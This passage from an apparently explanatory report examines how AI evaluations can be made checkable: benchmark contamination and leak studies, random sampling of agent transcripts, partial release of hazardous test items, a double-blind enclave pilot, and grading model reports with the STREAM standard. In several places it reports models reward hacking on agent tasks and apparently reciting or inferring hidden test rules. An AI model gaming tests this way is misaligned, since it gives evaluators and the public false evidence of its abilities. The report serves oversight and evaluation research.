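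The archive also helped to show what one test measures. In one task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning problems, a model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models did well on them. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the test measured only deduction, the answer to an item should not affect its group. Some models apparently tend to name particular animals, and part of their score reflects that tendency.

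### Cost, privacy and leaks

The proposal's answer on cost is convincing for a single evaluator. The responses exist once the test is over, so the evaluator has to convert, check and upload them but doesn't need any new runs. Running a shared archive costs more, because someone has to maintain the format, correct mistakes and pay for storage. The researchers accept that this needs lasting funding.

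Privacy and licences can justify withholding some items. An evaluator may have no right to republish an item that contains someone's medical history or copyrighted text. It can often still release the item's score, provided the score reveals nothing about the person.

On leaks, the researchers argue that a public list of items helps developers remove them from training data and helps outsiders investigate suspected cheating. The list only helps with removal if developers want to remove the items. SWE-bench Verified's problems were public and easy to identify, yet models from three companies had learned some of them. Under the proposal, evaluators can also hold back some items or delay their release.

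A less risky option is to publish a table of scores that identifies each item by number instead of showing its text. Outsiders could recompute the total, run a paired comparison, and calculate each item's difficulty and discrimination. They could also tell the evaluator that item 47 looks faulty, though only someone with access to the item could find out why. They would learn almost nothing that helps a model pass. Releasing the responses as well would reveal more, since a correct response often contains both the answer and enough detail to reconstruct the question.

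### Transcripts, and who chooses them

A table of scores shows which items a model passed but not how, so outsiders also need transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the record of an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. A useful transcript therefore includes the instructions and tools the agent started with, each step it took, what it submitted for scoring, and the reason the run ended.

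Releasing every transcript would expose most of the test, so developers often prefer to publish a few examples. These can mislead even if each one is genuine. If a model has 1,000 successful runs and 100 of them came from reward hacking, a developer can publish 50 of the other 900, and readers will see no cheating. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff naturally choose runs that are short, clear and impressive, and a run that succeeds through an odd shortcut is usually none of these.

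A random sample of 50 would contain about five of the hacked runs and would have less than a 1% chance of containing none. It would also show readers how common the problem is, which hand-picked examples cannot do. To make the sample credible, the developer should first finalize a numbered list of all the runs and their scores, then let someone else draw the numbers. If some of the chosen transcripts are too sensitive to release, the developer should report how many there are and not replace them. For example, if the developer withholds ten of the 50 transcripts and readers find two hacked runs among the other 40, the sample contains between two and 12 hacked runs, or 4% to 24%.

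Simple random sampling works badly when the conclusion depends on a few runs. A sample of 50 runs from 1,000 has a 5% chance of including any given run. If six successes on very long tasks account for most of a model's time horizon, the sample will probably contain none of them. The developer should release those six separately or let an independent reviewer read them. It should also sample the failures as well as the successes, so that outsiders can look for signs of a weak setup.

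Each published transcript also uses up a task, since it usually contains the question and, if the run succeeded, a solution. An evaluator who wants to publish 50 transcripts can release five runs of each of ten randomly chosen tasks, which exposes ten tasks instead of up to 50. Readers then see fewer of the test's tasks but more of how the model's behaviour differs between attempts at the same task.

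The loss is smallest when the test has no answer key to leak. Epoch AI runs models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. For each solution from its own attempts, it lists the model and the date, and links to the proof and the transcript where these are public. None of the models it had tested by late October 2026 could have learned the solutions in training, because their training data ended before anyone found them. Later models may learn from the published proofs, so the solved problems will be less useful for testing them.

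## Publishing part of a test when the whole cannot be released

Most tests, unlike a list of unsolved problems, have an answer key that a model could learn. Some also contain questions that would help a criminal. An evaluator can still publish part of such a test, but which part depends on whether the concern is contamination or misuse.

### How published items reach training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so they can accidentally include a published test or pages that copy its questions. ISED warns that a developer can also use released items to generate synthetic items and train on those. Even a private test can leak when an evaluator runs it, because the developer's servers receive every question sent to the model.

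*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduce benchmark items word for word. Each model received a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then kept generating text after its answer. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, and neither was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

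Reworded copies are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data for Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the contest site CodeForces. Many of these duplicates were probably written independently of the tests. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done for their own purposes.

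Developers' filters for removing test items mostly search for matching strings, so they miss nearly all of these duplicates. No single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of those from MBPP.

### Marker strings and overlap reports

Some evaluators put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of a published test. A developer can search its training data for the code and discard any file that contains it. An outsider can give a model the start of the code and see whether it completes the rest. A model that does has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code, though that document may not have included the answers.

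A model that cannot complete the canary string may still have learned the test. It may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it, or somebody may have copied the questions without it. Reworded questions will not contain it. The string also does nothing to keep the test out of training data unless the developer chooses to filter for it. ISED mentions canary strings as one way to detect contamination, but considers it generally difficult to keep any public information out of training data.

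Developers could settle more of this themselves, because they have the training data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* proposes that developers who report a score on a public test also publish their training data, or statistics on how much of the test it contains. Of the 30 models it examined, only nine met this standard. Four had openly licensed training data, and the developers of the other five had published their overlap statistics and methods. Correspondence with developers produced new information on three more.

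The reliability of an overlap statistic depends on the rule for finding matches. Olmo's developers had filtered their data in the standard way, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data for one stage of training. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it because the data were public, which is a reason to prefer data over statistics when a developer is willing to release the data. A developer that publishes only statistics should at least state the matching rule and report separate scores for the items that matched and those that did not.

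Outsiders who cannot see the training data have to rely on indirect signs of contamination. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, audited six models through their public interfaces and estimated that 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but the sample averaged only nine questions for each of the 57 subjects, so this could mean six questions out of nine.

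Estimating how much a leak raised a score is also hard. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, since a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all six problems that had not leaked, but its score still drops from 100% to 3.7% because the rest are marked wrong.

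On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the same correction cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. But the published percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 87% of the questions it had not recited and about 92% of those it had. If ERNIE had not learned the unrecited questions, and they were as difficult as the others, memorisation would have added only about five points to its score on the recited ones. It may have learned some of the unrecited questions too, because a model can learn a question without being able to recite it word for word. An evaluator needs unpublished questions to check this.

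### Reading the gap between public and held-out scores

A held-out set is a set of items that the evaluator keeps private. If a model does much better on the published items than on held-out items of the same difficulty, it has probably learned some of the published ones. GSM8K had no held-out set, so in 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a new set of similar problems, GSM1k, and looked for models whose accuracy dropped on it. An evaluator who holds items back from the start can divide one pool of questions at random instead of having to imitate an old test years later.

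A 2026 measurement uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives two models' scores on the original and changed tasks. The intervals below are rough calculations from those scores.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Gap | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
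| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 3 to 28 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 0 to 27 points |

For Kimi, the standard errors of the two scores are √(0.838 × 0.162 / 89), or 3.9 points, and √(0.68 × 0.32 / 89), or 4.9 points. The standard error of the gap is √(3.9² + 4.9²), or 6.3 points, so the interval is 15.8 plus or minus 12.3. This calculation uses the number of tasks, not attempts, as the sample size. It also treats the two versions as independent, so a paired calculation would probably give a narrower interval.

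Chance alone is thus unlikely to explain Kimi's gap, but the modified tasks may be harder. Both models lost a similar amount, as we would expect if the tasks were harder. Kimi lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek, and the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points. If we knew that DeepSeek was uncontaminated, these results would not be good evidence that Kimi was contaminated.

The best comparison is a model whose training data ended before anyone published the test. If it shows the same gap between published and held-out items, the held-out items are probably harder. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a related check, comparing models whose training data ended at different times. It tests them on Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about annual reports that its builder kept off the web until publication.

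Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, provides more direct evidence against Kimi. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list the task's instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the instructions don't mention any. A model that knows choral music might guess conventional ranges, so this case alone proves little. But when solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on only one. An automatic judge made these counts, so some of the nine may be lucky guesses.

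A small test can reveal contamination only if the gap between public and held-out scores is very large. With scores near 70% and equal numbers of public and held-out items, each set would need about 650 items for a five-point gap to exceed its 95% margin of error. If the developer of the invented 60-question test published half of it, the gap would have to be about 23 points. Holding back the other 30 questions would still protect the score on those questions, but a smaller gap would not show whether the model had learned the published ones.

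ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk of contamination, but considers the right proportion an open question.

A score can be inflated even when a model does equally well on the published and withheld parts of a test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. An evaluator who had published one half and withheld the other would have seen almost no gap, although both scores were badly inflated. The researchers then mixed in duplicates at a rate of four per 10,000 training items, their estimate for real training data, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 or 11 points. The experiment shows that reworded copies can inflate scores, but it does not show that Olmo's published MuSR score is too high, because the researchers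 found no copies of MuSR in the real Olmo data they searched.

Comparing different benchmarks may reveal this kind of inflation. In the experiments, most of the gains did not carry over to other tests in the same field. The comparison tests were imperfect, though, and Olmo scored close to chance on one of them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar check that outsiders can use, which is to see whether scores on one benchmark rise relative to another after the first becomes public. A held-out set therefore works best alongside a different test of the same ability.

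### When the questions themselves are dangerous

Publishing questions that contain instructions for a weapon does harm even if no model ever trains on them. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of such content: how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. ISED proposes giving different audiences different amounts of information. For the invented laboratory test, this could work as follows.

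| Audience | What it could receive | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The number of questions, how experts wrote and checked them, human scores, and a redacted or synthetic example | Judge whether the test is plausible and what the score means |
| Vetted governments and independent reviewers | The questions, the answer key and the transcripts | Check the test and the scoring |
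| The developer, if an outsider ran the test | The requests that got past its safeguards, and the model's answers | Fix the weakness |

Readers may be able to use the surrounding words to work out what has been redacted from a question. Before publishing it, an evaluator could ask an expert who has not seen the original to fill in the gaps with help from a strong AI model. A synthetic question avoids this problem but may be easier than the real ones. The evaluator could write ten synthetic questions, run the model being tested on them, and publish the score next to its score on the real test. If the scores differed greatly, readers would know not to treat the examples as typical, though ten questions are too few to reveal a small difference.

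Information about how the evaluator made the test is usually safer to release than the test's contents. A statement such as "Two virologists wrote the questions, two others checked them, and we discarded five" would not help an attacker. But the public has no way to confirm the evaluator's account.

An attestation from an independent party can fill that gap, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a government AI safety institute provide it. The attestation should cover the points below, because readers would learn almost nothing from the statement "independent experts reviewed our evaluation."

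| Point | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| The reviewer | Who it is, who chose and paid it, and its other ties to the developer |
| What it saw | All the items or a sample, who drew the sample, and whether it saw the answer key and transcripts |
| What it did | Whether it only read the material, or also answered questions, marked answers again or reran the model |
| What it did not get | Anything it asked for and the developer refused |
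| What it concluded | Specific findings, including faults and disagreements with the developer |
| Control of the text | Whether the developer could change or block the statement, and what it removed |

Suppose a national institute reviews the invented test, on which the model answered 37 of 60 questions correctly. It could write: "We read every question and the answer key. Our two virologists rejected the key's answers to four questions, and the model had received credit for three of those. Without those four questions, its score is 34 out of 56. We asked for the transcripts but did not receive them. The developer was allowed to remove hazardous details from this statement but removed none."

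The public would learn that errors in the answer key lower the score only from 62% to 61%, and that no independent reviewer had checked for reward hacking or refusals. The statement reveals no laboratory knowledge, and it could embarrass the institute if a later reviewer found ten faulty questions.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had shared its complete assessment with outside partners. That falls short of independent confirmation, because the statement came from the developer and did not include the partners' conclusions. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol was more independent, but it covered METR's own tests, and METR did not vouch for the questions OpenAI was withholding.

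### Ways to divide a test

Evaluators who fear contamination have four main arrangements to choose from, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public sample, with the rest private | The style and quality of the sample | The evaluator may choose unusually good examples |
| Public and private sets of matched difficulty | Whether a model does better on the public items | The sets may not be equally hard |
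| Regular replacement, with old items released | Every retired item, and old scores on it | New items cost money and may change the difficulty |
| Custody by a third party | Whatever the custodian reports | Everyone has to trust the custodian |

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and its published examples are not part of the live test. This protects every scored item, but readers have to trust that the examples resemble the real questions. A random sample from the live test would be better evidence, but the evaluator would have to retire those items.

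ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that require a model to work out an unfamiliar rule, has a public set, a "semi-private" set and a fully held-out set. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, explain that the organisers ran OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set because o3 runs on OpenAI's servers, so testing it exposes the questions to OpenAI. The organisers accept some risk to the semi-private set to test commercial models, and keep the fully held-out set for systems they can run without showing anyone the questions.

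A gap between a model's scores on ARC-AGI's public and semi-private sets suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. An evaluator can help readers compare their difficulty by publishing the scores of people and older models on both. If a group of people scores 60% on the public set and 52% on the semi-private one, an eight-point gap for a new model is not a sign of contamination.

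An evaluator can let outsiders audit a test eventually by regularly replacing its items and publishing the old ones. It might use 200 items for six months, release them with the answers, and start again with 200 new ones. To keep scores comparable, it would have to rerun some older models on each new set, but developers do not keep old models available forever. Each release may also help developers prepare for the next set, even if no live item leaks, because the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that training on some items of a benchmark can raise scores on the others.

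A third-party custodian holds the items and runs the tests. ISED thinks impartial organisations, including the government institutes in the international measurement network, are well suited to this role. A custodian has less reason than a developer to favour a particular model, and can test every company's models on the same terms. The custodian still has to send the questions to the developer's servers, unless the developer hands over the model.

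Secrecy also does not stop developers from choosing which results to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of three points, the highest score would be about six points too high. A custodian should therefore limit or publish the number of attempts.

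### Who holds the FrontierMath problems

Readers can't tell from the word "private" who has access to a test. Most FrontierMath problems were kept unpublished, which protected them from accidental collection from the web, but OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, had access to much of it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high FrontierMath score for o3, and later said it should have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems sooner.

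Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. A company can also use a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that scores best. Readers comparing o3 with a rival's model still needed to know that OpenAI, unlike its rivals, could study many of the questions. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, a reader who learns of such an arrangement later may stop trusting scores that were sound.

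Any report on a private test should state who paid for it, who holds the questions and answers, when they received them, and what they have agreed not to do with them. If the funder holds only part of the test, the evaluator can also publish separate scores for the problems the funder has and those it does not. Like a comparison between public and held-out items, this one is less reliable when the samples are small or the two sets differ in difficulty.

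### A test that the developer cannot read

An evaluator risks contamination if it gives a developer its questions, while a developer risks theft if it gives an evaluator its expensively trained model. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. The usual compromise is a contract in which the developer promises not to record the questions, though the evaluator cannot directly confirm that the developer kept this promise.

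In August 2026, Google announced a pilot of a technical alternative in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, using PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined for working with data that the parties do not share. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests. AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI systems, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

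The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and answers, and its staff judged the answers.

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The computer's operator cannot read the memory because the encryption key stays inside the hardware. The chips also sign a fingerprint of the running software, so people elsewhere can check that it is the software they agreed to. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps.

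1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side gives the other a mock version of its material, so that they can make their code work together.
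5. Both sides send their real material to the enclave in encrypted form. They can black out secret parts of their code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

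The design was meant to hide the prompts and answers from Google, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the evaluators. The pilot did not meet every condition of that design, because Gemini relies on some proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering to replace with open-source code. So AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran alongside the prompts, and the list of permitted functions did not cover all of it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

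The fingerprint check was incomplete too. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild an identical copy to confirm its fingerprint, because Google builds the system with private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report that contained the fingerprints.

An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this pilot, Google ran the cloud, owned the model and took part in the verification. There is no sign that it abused any of these roles, but the evidence that Google could not have read the prompts is weaker than its announcement suggests and depends partly on trusting Google. The enclave still protects the prompts better than an ordinary commercial service would, because Google would receive them there in readable form.

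The fingerprints identify the software but do not by themselves show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. An evaluator could look for large differences by sending the same harmless prompts to both versions and comparing the answers.

The method may be hard to extend to the tests that matter most for safety. The pilot used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together, though Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review, not computing power, are now the main bottleneck. Testing an agent that needs the internet would also break the rule that nothing leaves the enclave. And a developer that does not see the prompts or answers cannot fix the particular failures they reveal, unless the evaluator later shares some examples.

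The pilot was an advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five items from a public dataset, because this time both sides had something to protect. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure and show that such a test can be run, but they do not report Gemini's scores.

Even with a perfect enclave, the public could not tell whether the prompts were sensible or whether the evaluators had judged the answers correctly. AVERI could check both, since it handled the prompts and answers, but it also ran the test, and its representatives had helped define what counted as a harmful answer. A better reviewer would be an institute with no part in the test, such as another member of the international network. It could read the prompts in confidence, re-mark a random sample of the answers without seeing AVERI's marks, and publish an attestation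 giving the rate of agreement. MLCommons could release some of the prompts after retiring them, so that anyone could check what the reviewer had said about them.

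## Scoring a published report from outside

Few readers will see a test's questions, even after the evaluator retires them. Most have only the model report and have to work out what is missing from it. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets them do this one criterion at a time. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Much of it also applies to trials with human participants and to experts' attempts to draw dangerous answers out of a model, but these raise further issues that STREAM does not yet cover.

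### How STREAM grades a report

The standard began as a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, made in 2024 to analyse reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors extended the checklist independently, and the team merged their drafts. Then 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people used a nearly final version to grade two real model reports, and the team reworded criteria in response.

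The companies' involvement shaped STREAM. The team adapted or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as potentially sensitive, and tried not to require much more work than a rigorous evaluation already does. The standard is therefore closer to what a company could reasonably publish than to everything a sceptic might want, so a company has less excuse for a low grade.

| Category | Number of criteria | What the reader looks for |
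|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would count for or against danger, and an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The items, answer format and answer key, plus three criteria for human graders and three for a model grader |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budget |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
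| Baseline performance | 5 | Three criteria for a human baseline, or two for a test without one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions, time for review, and disagreements |

The 28 criteria never all apply to the same test. The criteria about graders don't apply to a multiple-choice test, and two others apply only to tests without a human baseline. For a test with a human baseline, 20 criteria apply if it is multiple-choice, and 23 if people or a model mark the answers.

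A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. It might say that the law made recruitment too difficult, or that older models already far outperform experts. Comparing the model only with other models is allowed, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model may look only slightly better than the last while the models become more dangerous over time.

The criteria on interpretation cover some information that test results alone cannot provide. The developer should predict how much the model will improve with better tools and prompts over the next three to six months. If anyone can download the model, the forecast should also extend 12 to 24 months ahead, since outsiders will keep modifying the model. The developer should also state how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

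A report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. To score 0.5, it must contain everything on a list of minimum requirements, and to score 1, it must also contain all or most of a longer list. Details from the longer list do not make up for a missing minimum requirement, so a report can contain useful information and still score 0.

Only information in the report counts toward its score. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores and the model report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. A journalist or official may not know that the paper exists, although the rule seems harsh to a specialist who does. The developer can usually fix the omission by adding a sentence.

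A developer loses no points for withholding sensitive details if it confirms that it gave those details to an independent party and the report includes that party's attestation.

An outside reader can apply the standard in six steps.

1. Take one model report and list its benchmarks in the field of interest.
2. For each benchmark, cross out the criteria that do not apply. The five on interpretation need grading only once for the whole report.
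3. For each remaining criterion, copy out the relevant passage and compare it with the minimum list, then with the longer one.
4. If the developer withheld something, look for an attestation that covers it.
5. Ask a second person to grade the report independently, and discuss the differences.
6. Look at the individual grades before adding them up.

Graders should use the detailed lists in the standard's appendix instead of the summary, because the two differ in places. For example, under the criterion on other test conditions, only the appendix includes whether the developer checked for contamination and whether the score it reported was the highest it obtained.

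### The 62% report, graded

Suppose the developer of the invented troubleshooting test expands its one-line result into a paragraph.

> We are concerned that small groups of novices could use the model to make a known virus. Their main obstacle is laboratory technique, so we tested whether the model can find the fault in a failed virology experiment. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and we used them all. Three staff virologists with PhDs wrote the questions and the answer key. We tested the released version of the model with its refusal training and content filter active, and did not try to get past either. In a single run without tools, the model answered 37 questions correctly (62%). Twelve second-year biology students averaged 60% on the same questions. We conclude that the model would give novices little help, and have released it with our standard safeguards.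 Our safety team had nine days to consider the results before release.

This reads like a reasonably open account. The test is multiple choice and has a human baseline, so 20 criteria apply.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and skill | 1 | Covers the actors, the virus, the skill and why it matters |
| Scores that would count | 0 | No threshold |
| Example item | 0 | None |
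| Number of items | 1 | All 60 |
| Answer format and scoring | 1 | Multiple choice with four options |
| Answer key | 0.5 | Authors and qualifications, but nothing about checks |
| Model version | 1 | The released version |
| Safeguards | 0.5 | A list, but no count of refusals and no reason for leaving the safeguards untested |
| Elicitation | 0 | No description of the prompts or harness |
| Score | 1 | 62% |
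| Uncertainty | 0 | No interval |
| Other test conditions | 0 | Nothing |
| Human sample | 0.5 | Number and background, but not recruitment |
| Human scores | 0.5 | An average without an interval |
| Human test conditions | 0 | No time limit or list of permitted resources |
| Conclusion | 0.5 | A conclusion and a decision, but not how much this test contributed |
| What would have changed the conclusion | 0 | Nothing |
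| Near-term predictions | 0 | Nothing |
| Time to consider the results | 1 | Nine days |
| Disagreements | 0 | Nothing |

The developer meets six criteria, partly meets five and fails nine, so the total is 6 + (5 × 0.5) = 8.5 out of 20.

Two of the zeros show how strict the minimum lists are. The developer disclosed that the model had no tools, but it scored zero for elicitation because the minimum also includes the prompts and any harness. It disclosed that it made only one run, which is on the longer list for uncertainty, but it scored zero there because it gave no interval or standard error.

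The developer mentions no limits to the test's relevance, such as the difference between choosing an answer and repairing an experiment. A stricter grader could therefore give the threat model half a point, for a total of 8.

### Gaps that should stop a reader

STREAM gives every criterion the same weight, although some matter far more than others to any particular conclusion. If the developer replaced the sentence about the nine days with a full description of its elicitation, the total would still be 8.5, but the report would be much more useful because readers could judge whether a better setup would have raised the model's score.

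McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies all the criteria, however high its total. They give half points only to recognise incomplete efforts. Readers can use the totals to compare how complete reports are, but they still have to decide what they can conclude from an incomplete one. The table lists the gaps that seem most serious.

| Missing fact | What a reader should not conclude without it |
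|---|---|
| The skill the questions require | Anything about the skill named in the report |
| The scores of people or familiar models | That the score is high or low |
| The model version, the active safeguards and the number of refusals | That the model lacks the skill |
| The prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts | That the score is close to the model's limit |
| The result that would have changed the developer's mind | That the developer's reasoning put the safety claim at any risk of failing |

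Missing elicitation details weaken the evidence from a low score much more than from a high one. Missing predictions or an unreported disagreement make the developer's process harder to trust, but readers can still interpret the score.

The invented report leaves out too much to support its main conclusion. The model missed 23 questions while its refusal training and filter were active, so some of those misses may have been refusals. If 12 were, the model answered 37 of the other 48 questions correctly, or 77%, which would be well above the students' average. Nobody outside the company could tell how many of the misses were refusals.

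The conclusion also does not follow from the published score. The model did about as well as the students, and the 60% threshold in the example report from McCaslin and colleagues means that such a result requires further testing. The developer still gets half a point, because a grader checks only whether the report states a conclusion and connects it to a decision. Readers have to judge the reasoning separately.

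### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the same procedure to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The analysts chose these from public reports on leading models by companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison. The three reports are therefore among the most detailed of that spring, and the industry as a whole probably did worse.

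Two of the three analysts graded most of the tests independently, recording the passages that supported each grade. All three then met to settle disagreements, mostly by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the grades and reasons to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections before finalising the results. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three discussed it.

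OpenAI met at least part of 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for its selection from LAB-Bench, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19, which it reached on two tests. These counts are not point totals, because a partly met criterion earns only half a point. A report that partly met 11 criteria and fully met none would have 5.5 points.

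The invented paragraph also at least partly meets 11 of the 20 criteria. It is much less informative than OpenAI's whole report, but its score supports the claim by McCaslin and colleagues that many criteria take only a few sentences to satisfy.

The denominators are a little puzzling. OpenAI made ProtocolQA open-ended, which should bring in three criteria on grading, while LAB-Bench is multiple choice and should not need them. From the rules alone, one would expect ProtocolQA to be scored out of 23 and LAB-Bench out of 20, but the reported figures are the reverse. The analysts published their reasons for each grade in accompanying files, and anyone relying on the exact fractions should check them there.

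The three companies often left out different things. All of them used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each company could have improved its report by including a kind of information that a competitor had already published.

To estimate how much developers could gain by copying one another, the analysts took the best grade that any test received on each criterion. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28 because alternative criteria for graders and baselines were not counted separately. For eight of the 23, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, the best report met it only partly, and no report met the remaining seven. A developer that copied the best example every time would score 8 + (8 × 0.5) = 12 out of 23, so adopting the best existing practices would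 have closed only part of the gap.

The seven unmet criteria include example items, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. Fear of contamination, misuse or copying by competitors may explain the first two omissions, but secrecy is a less plausible reason for the third. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not clearly state how results across those tests would combine to change its conclusion. OpenAI's safety policy mentions "indicative thresholds" that signal when a model may have reached a dangerous capability, so the company seems to have already worked out at least part of what would change its conclusion.

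Industry guidance may also have discouraged disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, divides information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public tier includes results on public benchmarks, main findings and a study's limitations. In-depth evaluation methods and detailed interpretation of results belong to the second tier, for trusted networks. The missing elicitation details and falsification conditions fall roughly into that second tier. A developer that followed the guidance would have trouble getting full marks from STREAM without attestations, though this does not show that the companies were following it.

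The study covers only three reports in one field, and the analysts accept that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. All three analysts also helped write STREAM, so they know the criteria well but have an interest in showing that the standard is useful. They do not report how often the two independent graders agreed, although STREAM asks developers to report this figure when people grade a test.

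The grades also describe reports as they stood in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives its authors' impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but it did not measure the change. Some of OpenAI's 2026 publications on other subjects still left out important numbers, such as how many of GPT-5.4's successes METR had rejected, but these examples are not enough to grade OpenAI's current reports. Anyone grading a newer report could start with the example item, the elicitation and the falsification conditions, because even the fullest reports of 2025 fell short on these.

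### Gaps across the public record

Grading a report with STREAM takes careful reading, so nobody can do it for thousands of models. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, describes an automated system that collects evaluation results and flags missing information. The system's builders reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who produce or use evaluations, and chose 28 fields that a record should contain. They applied the system to about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

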